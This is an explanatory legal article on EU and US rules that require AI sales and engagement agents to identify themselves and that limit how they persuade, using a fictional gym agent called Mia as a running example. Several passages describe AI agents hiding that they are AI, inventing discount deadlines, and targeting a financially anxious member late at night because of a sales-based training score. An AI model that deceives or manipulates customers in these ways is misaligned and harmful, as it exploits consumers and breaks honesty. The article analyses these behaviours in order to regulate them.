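# Legal duties of AI agents to identify themselves to consumers and to limit persuasion

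## What are sales and engagement agents, and what can the law ask of them?

Sales and engagement agents are AI systems that businesses use to win customers, keep them from leaving, or keep them talking. They work by web chat, text message and telephone, and can offer discounts, take payments and call customers back as well as answer questions. Some rules require these agents to identify themselves. Others limit how they may persuade, whether or not they have identified themselves. The European Union has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, alongside its consumer law. The United States relies mostly on older bans on deceptive selling and on a growing number of state laws.

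It is hard to say how many businesses use these agents. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up from about 13.5% in 2024, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). That figure includes firms that use AI only to sort invoices, so it is only an upper limit on the share that had a sales agent that year. In March 2026, the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)'s *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) found that businesses were already using agents in customer service and sales, mostly for narrow jobs such as processing refunds, and often with a handover to staff. Five months later, PYMNTS's *AI Voice Agents Take Over the Retail Sales Floor* (2026) described a Japanese retailer whose voice agent guided 30,000 shoppers through appliance purchases in two weeks, as many as a salesperson serving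 40 customers a day would see in 750 working days. That retailer may not be typical.

### From scripts to agents

A scripted chatbot follows a decision tree that a lawyer can read in full in an afternoon. When a customer types "cancel", the software matches the word to a branch and displays a paragraph that somebody at the company wrote beforehand.

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and can act along the way. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, rejects the standard textbook definition, under which anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them is an agent, because it would include a thermostat. He prefers a UK government definition based on autonomy, a sequence of steps and a high-level task. An ordinary chatbot built on a language model falls between a script and an agent, since it composes its own sentences but only replies. The border is not sharp,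 because a chatbot that can also apply a discount code and send a reminder the next day has most of what makes an agent.

Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a member who has just typed "cancel". It checks the contract date and how often the member has visited, chooses between offering a pause and a lower price, and writes a message with the offer. If the member doesn't reply, it sends a text the next morning. No employee writes the message or chooses when to send it. The company's lawyers can approve the agent's instructions and read sample transcripts, but they can't approve each sentence in advance because the agent writes it only after a customer makes contact.

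The difference also matters legally, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude simple rule-based replies from the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

### Whose interests an agent serves

Agents that look alike on screen can serve opposing interests, so it helps to sort them by who benefits when they succeed.

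A selling agent works for a business and succeeds when a customer signs up, spends more or decides not to cancel. The Japanese retailer's voice agent was a selling agent because the retailer ran it and gained from the sale, even if shoppers experienced it as help with choosing an appliance.

An engagement agent sustains a relationship with its user or prolongs use. The clearest examples are companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. The conversation may contain nothing for sale, but the company earns money from subscriptions or advertising, so it depends on the user coming back. The user often wants to come back too, but their interests conflict when the user would be better off logging off. The CMA sees a heightened risk of manipulative design where agents "optimise for engagement, conversion, or other commercial objectives", which covers both engagement and sales agents.

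A buying agent searches, negotiates or buys for a consumer. The CMA describes a hypothetical one that monitors a household's subscriptions, looks for cheaper insurance and broadband, and switches suppliers within limits the customer has set. Such agents are at an early stage, but simpler AI shopping tools are already common. Busch cites a McKinsey survey in which 46% of EU consumers used AI tools to discover products and 63% used them to compare offers or learn about product features.

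A buying agent is meant to act for the consumer, but it usually comes from a company that may sell its own products or take money from partners. Busch points out that the consumer can rarely see how the agent makes its decisions, and so can rarely tell whether a recommendation reflects her own preferences or the supplier's income. A "shopping assistant" that earns commission from shops therefore falls somewhere between a buying agent and a selling agent, and the consumer cannot tell where from its name.

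### Disclosure duties and persuasion limits

A disclosure duty is a legal requirement to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, or whose interests it serves. It does not change the sales pitch, but it gives people information they can use to judge it. A persuasion limit legally prohibits certain ways of influencing consumers, even if the agent has identified itself.

A business can obey the rules on disclosure while breaking the rules on persuasion, or the reverse. A chat agent could open with "I'm an AI assistant" and then invent a deadline for a discount. A phone agent with a human name and a human-sounding voice could quote every price correctly and pressure nobody, yet leave the customer believing that she spoke to a person. The European Commission makes the same separation within the AI Act, saying that meeting the transparency duties does not show that the use of a system is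 lawful.

Disclosure is easy to provide and spares courts from deciding how much pressure is too much, but it works only if people become more careful once they know they are dealing with an AI. Limits on persuasion don't depend on customers being careful. However, someone has to decide which persuasion to prohibit, which is hard because all selling is persuasion and most of it is harmless.

Disclosure itself can mean three different statements, and a law that requires one of them need not require the others.

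An agent that says it is an AI corrects a consumer's mistaken belief that it is a person. People extend courtesies to a person that they would not extend to software, such as hesitating to hang up or waste somebody's time. They may also assume that a person who makes a promise has the authority to make it. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) advises businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI when this might affect their decisions.

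The statement "I act for this company" corrects a customer's mistake about whom an agent works for. In a shop, the uniform and the till already make this clear. A text from an unknown number has no such cues, and neither does a general-purpose assistant that the customer has come to think of as her own. The statement becomes more important as agents begin to book, negotiate and buy for many different principals. The European Commission expects agents under the AI Act to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act.

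The disclosure "I am paid to recommend this" concerns a single recommendation. An agent may disclose that it is an AI and which company is behind it, and still steer the customer towards whichever product earns a commission. The CMA gives the example of a price-comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and then finds deals. It tells such a business to be open about how it ranks the results and about any links with suppliers. This disclosure works poorly in a greeting at the start of the chat, because the agent has not yet recommended anything.

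The last statement is also the hardest to apply to software, because nobody pays an AI agent. But its developers may have trained it with a score that rises with every sale, which can bias its recommendations much as commission biases a salesperson's. The usual advertising labels include no wording to disclose this kind of training.

### The people and standards in the rules

The AI Act divides responsibility between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. The European Commission interprets this authority as deciding whether and how to use the system, which does not require control over the technology. One company can be both provider and deployer.

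Consumer law has a simpler term, "trader", which in the EU means a business dealing with consumers. The EU's general ban on misleading and aggressive selling, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), covers all traders. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (DFA), a proposal of 11 November 2026 for a regulation to replace the UCPD, explains that the directive also covers traders established outside the EU if they target consumers inside it.

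Under EU law, whether a practice is misleading depends on how it would affect the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds no need to fundamentally revise this benchmark. Agents still put some strain on it, because an average consumer can stand in for the many people who see a poster, but a sales agent may tailor everything it says to one particular person.

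A dark pattern is a design that uses deception, pressure or obstruction to steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include fake countdown timers and hidden information. *Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing by the law firm A&L Goodbody, quotes a Commission working paper that locates dark patterns in the design of "digital interfaces or system architecture". "System architecture" might cover the way a company trains and instructs an agent, although the examples all come from screens.

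### Why rules written for screens fit conversations badly

Much consumer protection is designed for a person looking at a page. Busch gives the example of the EU rule that a consumer must explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay, which online shops usually meet with a labelled button. He is concerned with buying agents that deal directly with a shop's software and bypass the button. There is also no button to press when a customer agrees to a contract by voice.

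The newest proposal, the DFA, uses the same vocabulary. Its Article 10(1) would forbid traders to design, organise or operate "online interfaces" in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). A chat window on a company's website is plausibly part of an online interface, but a telephone call fits less easily. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the text is technology-neutral and whether it protects consumers well when AI agents are involved. Parliament and Council have yet to take positions, so the wording may change.

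Pressure tactics can be harder to detect in an agent's conversations than on a web page. An inspector can photograph a countdown timer on a page, reload the page and watch the timer start again. An agent writes a different conversation for each customer, and the pressure may lie in the order of the arguments or the timing of a text. If a customer objects to the price, the agent can restate it in weekly amounts. If she says she wants to sleep on it, the agent can mention that the offer ends tonight. A hidden cancel button is easy to recognize as an obstruction, but an agent that asks one more friendly question before every cancellation may never send a message that looks wrong on its own.

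Keeping a notice prominent is also difficult in speech and in long text threads. Rules for screens can prescribe a notice's size and position, but a spoken notice lasts only as long as it takes to say, and a notice at the start of a text thread that runs for months scrolls out of sight.

The broader standards carry over more easily. Busch expects rules on button text and font size to lose their value, but expects the requirement of genuine consent and the ban on distorting consumers' decisions to last. If a business keeps its conversation logs, investigators also have a word-for-word record of each customer's exchange, which screens often do not provide.

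### An example: Mia

Mia is a fictional AI agent that sells memberships for a fictional gym chain with clubs in Europe and the United States. It sells twelve-month memberships at 40 euros or dollars a month by web chat, text message and phone. After the first year, a membership renews monthly until the member cancels. Mia opens every conversation by giving its name and the chain's. It does not mention that it is an AI, and on the phone it has a warm, natural voice.

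The chain licenses a general-purpose language model from an AI company that sells the same model to many other businesses. The chain's own staff wrote Mia's instructions, connected it to the membership system and trained it further on past conversations, each of which was given a score. Conversations earned points if the customer signed up, or if a member who had asked about cancelling was still paying three months later. The score did not reflect whether customers were later glad of their decision. The staff told Mia to be friendly and helpful, and did not tell it to mislead or pressure anybody.

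Mia has access to the pages newcomers viewed on the chain's website, any sign-up they abandoned, and whatever they have typed or said. It has much more information about members: their age and address, their payment history, the date of every visit, and the full record of earlier conversations, in which people mention injuries, diagnoses and troubles at home. It has no access to bank accounts or medical files.

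Mia can start conversations as well as answer them, and it chooses the time, tone and argument. It can offer discounts of up to 25% and decide how long they last. It can take payment, conclude the contract and pause a membership. When a customer wants to cancel, it can process the cancellation at once or discuss it first. It can also transfer customers to a human employee during office hours. Between payments it texts members about their training, and some reply as they would to a friend, so it is partly an engagement agent. It also recommends a protein powder whose maker pays the chain a commission on each order.

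One gym member joined after a divorce. Her record shows that she worries about money towards the end of the month and answers texts fastest after eleven at night. She is in her fourteenth month of membership and has not visited for six weeks. Late on the 28th she writes that she thinks she should cancel.

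## When must an AI agent identify itself in the European Union?

The gym member who writes to Mia cannot tell that software will answer her. If she lives in the EU, the company behind Mia has had to tell her since 2 August 2026, when Article 50(1) of the AI Act began to apply. The duty covers any AI system "intended to interact directly with natural persons", according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. The provider must build the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The law also exempts systems it authorises for fighting crime, but that exception is irrelevant to selling.

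Nearly all the detail comes from guidelines that the Commission published on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duty took effect. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, and Article 50 has applied for only four months. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators will probably start from them. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, already explains Article 50 to companies using the Commission's four conditions and its phrase about agents "capable of interacting" with people. At each step below, it therefore matters whether a requirement comes from the Article or only from the Commission's reading of it.

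### Which conversations count

The European Commission divides the sentence into four conditions, and a system must meet all of them.

It must be an AI system, which Mia is and a scripted chatbot is not.

The system must be intended to interact, meaning that both sides can contribute and the system responds to what the person has said or done. A single question and answer is enough, and the person need not start the conversation. A sales text that Mia sends unprompted therefore counts if the customer can reply and Mia will respond. A promotional message that nobody can answer does not count, even if an AI wrote it for one customer. Other parts of Article 50 do little to ensure that the recipient of such a message learns an AI wrote it. Article 50(2) requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, but the recipient doesn't see them. Article 50(4) requires a visible label on AI-written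 text only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, and DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) places product advertisements outside that category.

The interaction must also be direct, with no human intermediary, and must be with a natural person rather than another machine. Both conditions create gaps, discussed below.

For agents, the European Commission reads the word "intended" loosely, to cover any agent *capable* of interacting with people while it carries out its tasks. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, written by lawyers at the firm Stibbe, points out that this goes beyond the literal text, under which the duty depends on what the system is for. The broader reading is practical because an agent built to compare restaurants may end up phoning one. The difference hardly matters for a selling agent, because its purpose is to talk to customers.

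A company cannot avoid this duty by moving its agent abroad. A provider outside the EU has the same duty if people in the EU use its system's output, except where that use is incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised.

### Saying whom the agent acts for

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines covers agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate or conclude contracts, or buy things. The European Commission requires more of these agents than of ordinary chatbots. Providers must design them to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". A provider that cannot reliably predict whether its agent will meet people must build the disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. This includes contact with an employee who answers the phone for a company. The agent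 should also identify itself to whoever gave it the task, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation and reporting.

The reference to architecture makes engineering sense. A business can overwrite an instruction that tells a language model to identify itself, and the model can fail to follow it in a long conversation. If ordinary code adds the notice to the first message, the notice appears every time.

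William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) calls this a "decisively agentic reading" of Article 50(1). The Article supports only half of that reading. It requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, but it does not mention whose system it is.

The European Commission also added the part about the principal late. In its consultation draft of May 2026, *Bozza linee guida Commissione UE sugli obblighi di trasparenza dell'AI Act* (2026), it told providers to have their agents disclose that they are agents, but did not mention a principal. It added the principal in the July version, explaining briefly that people need to know where an agent comes from, who delegated authority to it and who is accountable for what it does.

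Other passages of the final guidelines are hard to reconcile with this. The European Commission lists only the "artificial, non-human nature" of the counterpart as the content of the notice. It leaves disclosures "not specific to the AI origin of the interaction" to other legislation when it compares Article 50(1) with consumer law. Article 50(6) preserves deployers' transparency duties under other EU and national laws, which also suggests that Article 50 was not meant to contain every disclosure a customer might need.

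The best argument for the Commission is that the transparency duties exist to reduce impersonation, deception and manipulation, and to let people make informed decisions. If an assistant discloses that it is an AI but conceals that a seller runs it, the customer lacks information that may matter more to her decision. A court could hold that such a notice does not really inform her. But Article 50(1) specifies what people must be informed of, and a fine of up to 15 million euros needs a clearer legal basis than a general purpose. A provider that disclosed the AI but not the principal would probably win in court on Article 50(1). It would still run a risk under consumer law, where hiding the seller may count as misleading.

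Even if the courts accept paragraph 31 in full, it won't require AI agents to disclose every hidden interest. A shopping assistant that takes commission from retailers can truthfully tell a consumer that it acts on her behalf, and the paragraph doesn't require it to mention the commission.

### When and how the notice must appear

Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information no later than the first interaction, in a "clear and distinguishable manner". The European Commission takes this to mean a disclosure that people will notice, understand and be able to tell apart from its surroundings. Providers may choose the form. A greeting, a label beside the input box, an AI label at the top of an email or a spoken sentence at the start of a call is enough.

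Some common forms are not enough by themselves:

- a line in the terms and conditions, the web address or the documentation
- a watermark or metadata that the user cannot perceive
- the bare word "assistant", or a human-like presentation that may mislead
- a general banner such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical remark such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models), which doesn't explain that the counterpart is not human
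- on the telephone, a tone or jingle

The European Commission's guidelines are less clear about how often the notice must appear. In one paragraph, the Commission says that a single prominent notice before the system's first interaction with a particular person is enough in most cases. In another, it says that the notice should appear at least once at the start of an interactive session. The two have the same effect for a customer who opens a web chat once. For a text thread that has run for fourteen months, they could mean one notice in total or one each time the conversation resumes, and the guidelines do not define when a session ends.

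The Commission considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" in riskier settings. It lists systems that deal with children, elderly people or people with disabilities; conversations with users who may be distressed or at risk of addiction-like behaviour; financial, insurance, legal and health advice; complaints handling; and companions that users may become attached to. Ordinary selling is not on the list, so an agent that sells shoes to adults can usually identify itself just once. The guidelines warn that people stop reading notices they see too often but give no interval for the reminders, so a provider of a companion chatbot has to find the right frequency itself.

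An agent must also identify itself when somebody asks what it is. In May the European Commission only encouraged providers to ensure this, but in July it wrote that they "must". The duty also applies when a person seems to mistake the agent for a human, even if she doesn't ask. If a member asks Mia which of the clubs it trains at, her question shows that she thinks Mia is a human colleague of the receptionist, and Mia should correct her. A provider could object that Article 50(5) requires the information only by the first interaction. But this objection is weaker than the one about principals, because an agent that later denies being an AI, or plays along with the mistake, undoes the disclosure that Article 50(1) requires.

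### When the AI is obvious

A provider does not have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if that is already obvious. The European Commission judges what is obvious by the "average consumer" standard in EU consumer law. The provider must identify who is likely to encounter the system, including people it did not target. It then considers how attentive an average member of that audience is, and whether that person would recognise the AI in the actual conversation. The provider must be able to show that they would.

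The guidelines confine the exception for obvious AI to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". People who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one when it writes to them, so the Commission rejects the argument that everybody knows about chatbots by now. Its examples of obvious AI are a code assistant sold only to professional developers, an in-house tool for trained staff, AI characters in a single-player video game, and AI in a home appliance that only helps to run the appliance. Its counterexamples include helpdesk chatbots. The exception is harder to rely on when an AI agent has a human-sounding voice, a photograph of a person or highly personalised replies, all features that companies like to give their AI sales agents.

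The Commission seems to go further than the text on one point. It says that a provider cannot rely on the exception if the general public can use the system and that public includes vulnerable people to whom the AI is less obvious. Almost any consumer service fits that description. This reading would make the test depend on the least experienced user rather than the average consumer, and a court might be more lenient. The Stibbe lawyers in Lexgo's series think that a clearly labelled chatbot, or a synthetic voice that nobody could mistake for a human one, needs no further disclosure. For the labelled chatbot, the disagreement is mostly theoretical because the label already gives the notice.

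Engagement agents face an additional rule. Before a consumer is bound by a contract for a paid companion app, the trader must disclose the service's main characteristics, which may include the fact that it runs on AI. The European Commission notes that this duty comes from consumer law and applies even when it is obvious that the app uses AI.

### Where the duty stops

Article 50(1) binds providers, not deployers. A large company that builds its own agent is usually both, so the duty still applies to it. Mia's gym chain is a provider because it built Mia on a licensed model, trained it further and runs it under its own name. Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, such as the one the chain licensed, and the European Commission only encourages the makers of these models to build in features that help an AI identify itself.

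The gap arises when a business rents a finished agent. Suppose a gym subscribes to a sales agent whose vendor has included a proper notice. The gym's web designer then shrinks the chat window until the notice no longer shows, or the owner renames the agent "Anna from reception". Article 50(1) places the duty on the vendor, not the gym. The vendor must keep people informed throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it, but may not know what the gym has done. Vendors can protect themselves with a notice that their customers cannot switch off and with contract terms, and William Fry recommends terms that restrict the removal of marks and labels.

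A business that changes the agent enough becomes a provider itself. The European Commission gives the example of a company that modifies another provider's system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. It is less clear whether rewriting the agent's instructions counts as such a modification. The answer matters because many businesses will adapt rented agents this way.

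A different duty may close part of this gap for telephone calls. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which the AI Act defines as AI-generated image, audio or video content that resembles, for example, existing persons and falsely appears authentic. The European Commission reads "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, including realistic AI personas and voices. On that reading, "Anna from reception" speaking in a natural human voice could be a deepfake, and the gym would have to disclose that the voice is AI-generated. This stretches the word "existing", because the voice does not resemble any real Anna. The duty also would not cover text chat, because the definition of a deepfake does not include text.

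A company can also avoid the disclosure duty in Article 50(1) by putting a person between the AI and the customer. A customer service employee who drafts replies with an AI tool need not mention it. The European Commission tries to stop companies from exploiting this. It says that a company is not exempt merely because staff could have stepped in, and that in a service that mixes human and AI replies, each AI-written reply requires disclosure unless people acting as the customer's main contacts have "properly reviewed and sent" it. According to the Stibbe lawyers in Lexgo's series, an employee who copies and pastes the AI's suggestion has not reviewed it, because she has to assess it and make her own decision.

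The guidelines do not explain what counts as proper review of a chat message. They are more specific about published text under Article 50(4). According to DLA Piper's summary, the reviewer of such text needs competence, enough information and time, and real authority to change or reject it. An employee who approves a message every four seconds would not meet that standard. But a sales desk could meet it and still send our gym member an argument that an AI chose using her file, under a real employee's name and without telling her about the AI. She could not tell from the message whether the employee had read it; only the company's logs would show that.

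Article 50(1) also doesn't cover exchanges between machines, as long as nobody intends the output to reach a person. The exclusion ends if the output does reach one, so an agent that passes its messages to a customer through another agent still has to disclose itself. A negotiation between Mia and a consumer's own buying agent is harder to classify, because the consumer may see only the result. The European Commission partly addresses this by expecting the consumer's agent to identify itself to her at key steps, including when it relies on another AI system's output, but doesn't say that it must tell her the other system's arguments. Mia often cannot tell whether a person or an agent is typing, and since a person is reasonably likely, it should identify itself in either case.

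### Emotion recognition

One disclosure duty does fall on the business that uses the agent. Under Article 50(3), the deployer of an emotion recognition system must tell everyone exposed to it that the system is operating, whether it analyses conversations live or from recordings. The notice does not have to say anything else, such as why the deployer uses the system, although data protection law may require that explanation separately.

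The AI Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The transparency guidelines refer to separate guidelines on high-risk AI for the details. In May 2026 those were a draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

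The duty is broad in telephone sales. The European Commission's draft gives the example of a call-centre system that uses vocal tone, pitch and volume to gauge whether customers are satisfied, or to decide when to pass an angry caller to a human. The duty applies even if the system does not identify the caller. It would also apply to an example from DLA Piper, an AI adviser on a financial firm's website that reads stress from a customer's face and voice. Because the duty also covers "intentions", a company has to inform a caller if its customer-retention agent judges from her voice whether she really means to cancel.

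An agent may detect from a caller's voice that the caller is tired without giving notice under Article 50(3), even if tired people are easier to sell to, because pain and fatigue count as physical states and not emotions. It may also detect a raised voice or a whisper without giving notice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

Text is mostly exempt because words are not biometric data. The European Commission's draft says that language-based companions are not specifically classified as high-risk, but may become so if their makers intend them to infer emotions from, for example, voice or video calls. The draft also treats software that scans text for extreme content as involving no biometric data. However, it counts keystroke analysis, which examines how a person types, as a behavioural biometric. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports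 that the Commission's guidelines on banned practices cover inferring emotions from keystrokes.

Strangely, the chain would have to inform a member if Mia inferred from her typing rhythm that she was anxious, but not if Mia inferred it from her message that she lies awake over her rent, although the message is much better evidence. The member's habit of answering fastest after eleven at night is probably ordinary usage data too. Article 50(3) therefore does not cover the most useful kind of mood-reading for a text-based selling agent.

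Whether a phone agent counts as an emotion recognition system may also depend on how it works. Some agents convert speech to text first, so the language model receives only words. Others feed the sound directly into the model, whose replies can then vary with the caller's tone although nobody programmed it to detect emotions. The definition covers systems whose purpose is to recognize emotions. A company could argue that its agent has no such purpose, and a regulator could reply that rewarding the agent for calming angry callers gives it one.

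### Dates, fines and complaints

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment did not delay the duty to identify an AI, so even an agent launched in 2024 has had to identify itself since 2 August 2026. It did give generative systems on the market before that date four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks, but that period has also ended.

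The amendment also postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition systems. The new date for standalone systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The amendment did not postpone the notice required by Article 50(3), so a call centre that uses emotion recognition must already inform callers, long before the other high-risk requirements apply.

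A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a small chain with a turnover of 20 million euros risks a fine of at most 600,000 euros.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office is responsible only where one company supplies both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Mia runs on another company's model, so the chain would deal with a national authority, which varies by country. In Ireland, according to William Fry, existing sectoral regulators supervise companies, and a bill would create an AI Office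 of Ireland to coordinate them.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to these authorities, even if it did not affect them. But a customer who has been deceived into thinking an agent is a person has no reason to complain, so authorities will have to rely on suspicious customers, competitors, former employees and their own test calls. The European Commission (2026) announced that its enforcement powers and those of national authorities would begin on 2 August. Four months later, no authority appears to have announced a decision or fine under Article 50.

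### What Mia must say

Mia opens every conversation with its own name and the chain's, but doesn't tell people that they are talking to an AI system. Article 50(1) clearly requires that disclosure, though it may not require either name. Mia can't rely on the exception for cases where the use of AI is obvious, because it has a human name and a natural voice and deals with the general public.

This is easy to fix in web chat. Mia's first message could read "I'm Mia, an AI system working for [chain name]", and a label beside the input box could repeat this for as long as the chat is open. Introducing her only as "Mia, your membership assistant" would not be enough.

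By text, Mia should include the same sentence in its first message to each person, even when it writes unprompted. After that, the uncertainty about sessions applies, as does the Commission's list of riskier settings, since some members confide in Mia. Signing every message "Mia (AI)" would add a few characters and settle most of the doubt. When the member writes on the 28th that she thinks she should cancel, it is safest for Mia to identify itself again before offering her anything. If she asks whether she is talking to a real person, Mia must say no.

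Mia must say that it is an AI at the start of a phone call, before the sales pitch. The European Commission suggests spoken reminders in longer calls, particularly after an interruption or when the AI's role changes, such as when Mia switches from processing a cancellation to selling a cheaper plan. If the chain also uses software to analyse callers' voices for emotions or intentions, the chain must tell them so separately.

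Article 50 does not require Mia to mention its training score, the commission on the protein powder, or why it texts this member at eleven at night. Once Mia has identified itself, Article 50 also does not stop it from answering her with a discount that expires at midnight. Any limit on such a discount has to come from the AI Act's ban on manipulation or from consumer law.

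## When must an AI agent identify itself in the United States?

The United States has no federal law like Article 50 of the AI Act. Whether Mia must tell an American customer that it is an AI depends on where the customer is, whether the conversation is typed or spoken and, in Utah, whether the customer asks. The nearest thing to a national rule is Section 5, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) predicts that Section 5 will often require disclosure, but only where a customer would not expect a chatbot and knowing about it would probably affect her choice or conduct. Both conditions have to be established case by case.

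A few states have gone further, and in January 2026 DLA Piper listed five with laws on AI in ordinary commercial conversations: California, New Jersey, Maine, Utah and Colorado. Colorado has since rewritten its law, and the table shows the new version. Several states have separate, stricter laws for companion chatbots.

| State | Trigger | Timing | Outside the law | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
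| California (2019) | Using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity and knowingly deceive them about what it says, to prompt a sale or sway a vote | No set time; disclosure removes liability | Phone calls; bots that describe the offer truthfully | None named in the section | None in the section |
| New Jersey (2020) | Using an online bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate, or to seek political support | At the outset | Phone calls; companies that merely host a platform | The state, in a civil action; the Attorney General for injunctions | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 per offence |
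| Maine (2025) | Using a chatbot or other computer technology in trade so that a reasonable consumer may think it is human | Not specified | Bots that no reasonable consumer would take for a person | As under the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act | As under that act |
| Utah (2024, narrowed in 2025) | A clear question about whether the speaker is an AI; or a high-risk interaction in a licensed occupation | On request; for the licensed occupations, at or before the start | Securities and insurance sales; agents that disclose at the outset and throughout | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation |
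| Colorado (from 1 January 2027) | Automated technology that materially influences a decision in one of seven fields, such as lending or housing | Before use; a public notice is enough | Advertising, marketing and product recommendations | Attorney General only | Up to $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to put it right |

### How the state laws work

California's law, which took effect on 1 July 2019, is the oldest of these and the hardest to break. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online with "intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity", but only if the user also has the purpose of "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication" and is trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote. According to Steptoe's *No Bots About It*, the law's drafters were thinking partly of election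 interference, such as Twitter bots posting about fake news.

A prosecutor therefore has to prove one deception about who is speaking and another about what was said. A company that deliberately passes its bot off as a woman called Anna seems to be within the law if the bot describes the product accurately. DLA Piper warns that the required intent may often be hard to prove. AI agents make this harder, because the person or company using the bot must have the intent. If Mia makes up a deadline that nobody at the gym chain told it to use, there may be no person who knowingly deceived the customer.

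Assembly Bill 410, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), would have replaced this test by amending section 17941. According to a summary by the legislative tracking service LegiPlex, the bill would have required bots, including those that run on generative AI, to disclose what they are before any interaction. The Assembly passed the bill, but on 29 August 2025 a committee held it "under submission", which usually means the bill dies without a vote. It does not appear to have moved again before the two-year session ended in November 2026.

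The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 4563* was introduced with California's requirements of intent to mislead and knowing deception, but a later marked-up version shows those words struck through. The final law, *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019), does not mention intent. It requires anyone who uses an online bot in connection with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate to disclose the bot clearly "at the outset". A seller who forgets the notice is liable for the same $2,500 as one who planned the deception.

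Mia's owner could still dispute the meaning of two words in New Jersey's act, "merchandise" and "bot". The act doesn't define "merchandise", but a court would probably borrow the definition in the state's much older Consumer Fraud Act, which includes services. Otherwise, Mia would need a notice to sell a tub of protein powder but not a membership. The act defines "bot" as an automated online account whose posts no live person directly generates, which describes a fake profile on a social network better than a chat window on a company's own website. A defence lawyer would raise that point, but a court would probably include the chat window anyway, since the act explicitly covers websites and apps.

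The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits a business from using a chatbot in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking that she is dealing with a human, unless the business clearly notifies her otherwise. The business's intent is irrelevant, and DLA Piper notes that a plaintiff need not prove that the chatbot misled or harmed anybody. The statute covers both speech and text. It also covers "any other computer technology", so it can apply to a simple scripted chatbot that falls outside the EU's AI Act.

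Maine's rule is close to the EU's, which has an exception for obvious AI, but the burden of proof differs. In the EU the provider has to show that the AI was obvious, while in Maine whoever brings the case has to show that a reasonable consumer might have been misled. Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* points out that Maine's statute also doesn't specify when in the conversation the notice must come or how often. A company would struggle to defend a notice that came after the customer had paid, but it might be able to defend one that came halfway through the sales pitch.

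In ordinary consumer transactions, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business to disclose that it is using AI only after a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether the other party is a human or an AI. "Are you a real person?" qualifies, but asking Mia which of the clubs it trains at does not. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that second question should prompt Mia to correct the consumer's mistaken belief that it is human. The Utah rule does not cover sales of securities and insurance, according to Alston & Bird.

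Utah is stricter with occupations that require a state licence or certificate. People in those occupations must prominently disclose the AI in "high-risk" interactions, even if nobody asks. These include collecting health, financial or biometric data, and giving personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. The notice must be spoken at the start of a spoken interaction, or given in writing before a written one begins. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* explains that, until 2025, the duty covered every consumer interaction in a regulated occupation. Members often tell Mia about their injuries, which is health data, but selling gym memberships is presumably not a licensed occupation. The stricter rule could apply if the chain employed licensed physiotherapists who used Mia to advise patients.

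Utah also has a safe harbour. The state will not enforce the disclosure rules against a business whose agent clearly says, at the start and throughout the interaction, that it is generative AI, an AI assistant, or not human. Outside the safe harbour, the Division of Consumer Protection can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation, and a court can make it give up the money it earned and order payment to injured customers. The business can't defend itself by saying that the AI made the statement.

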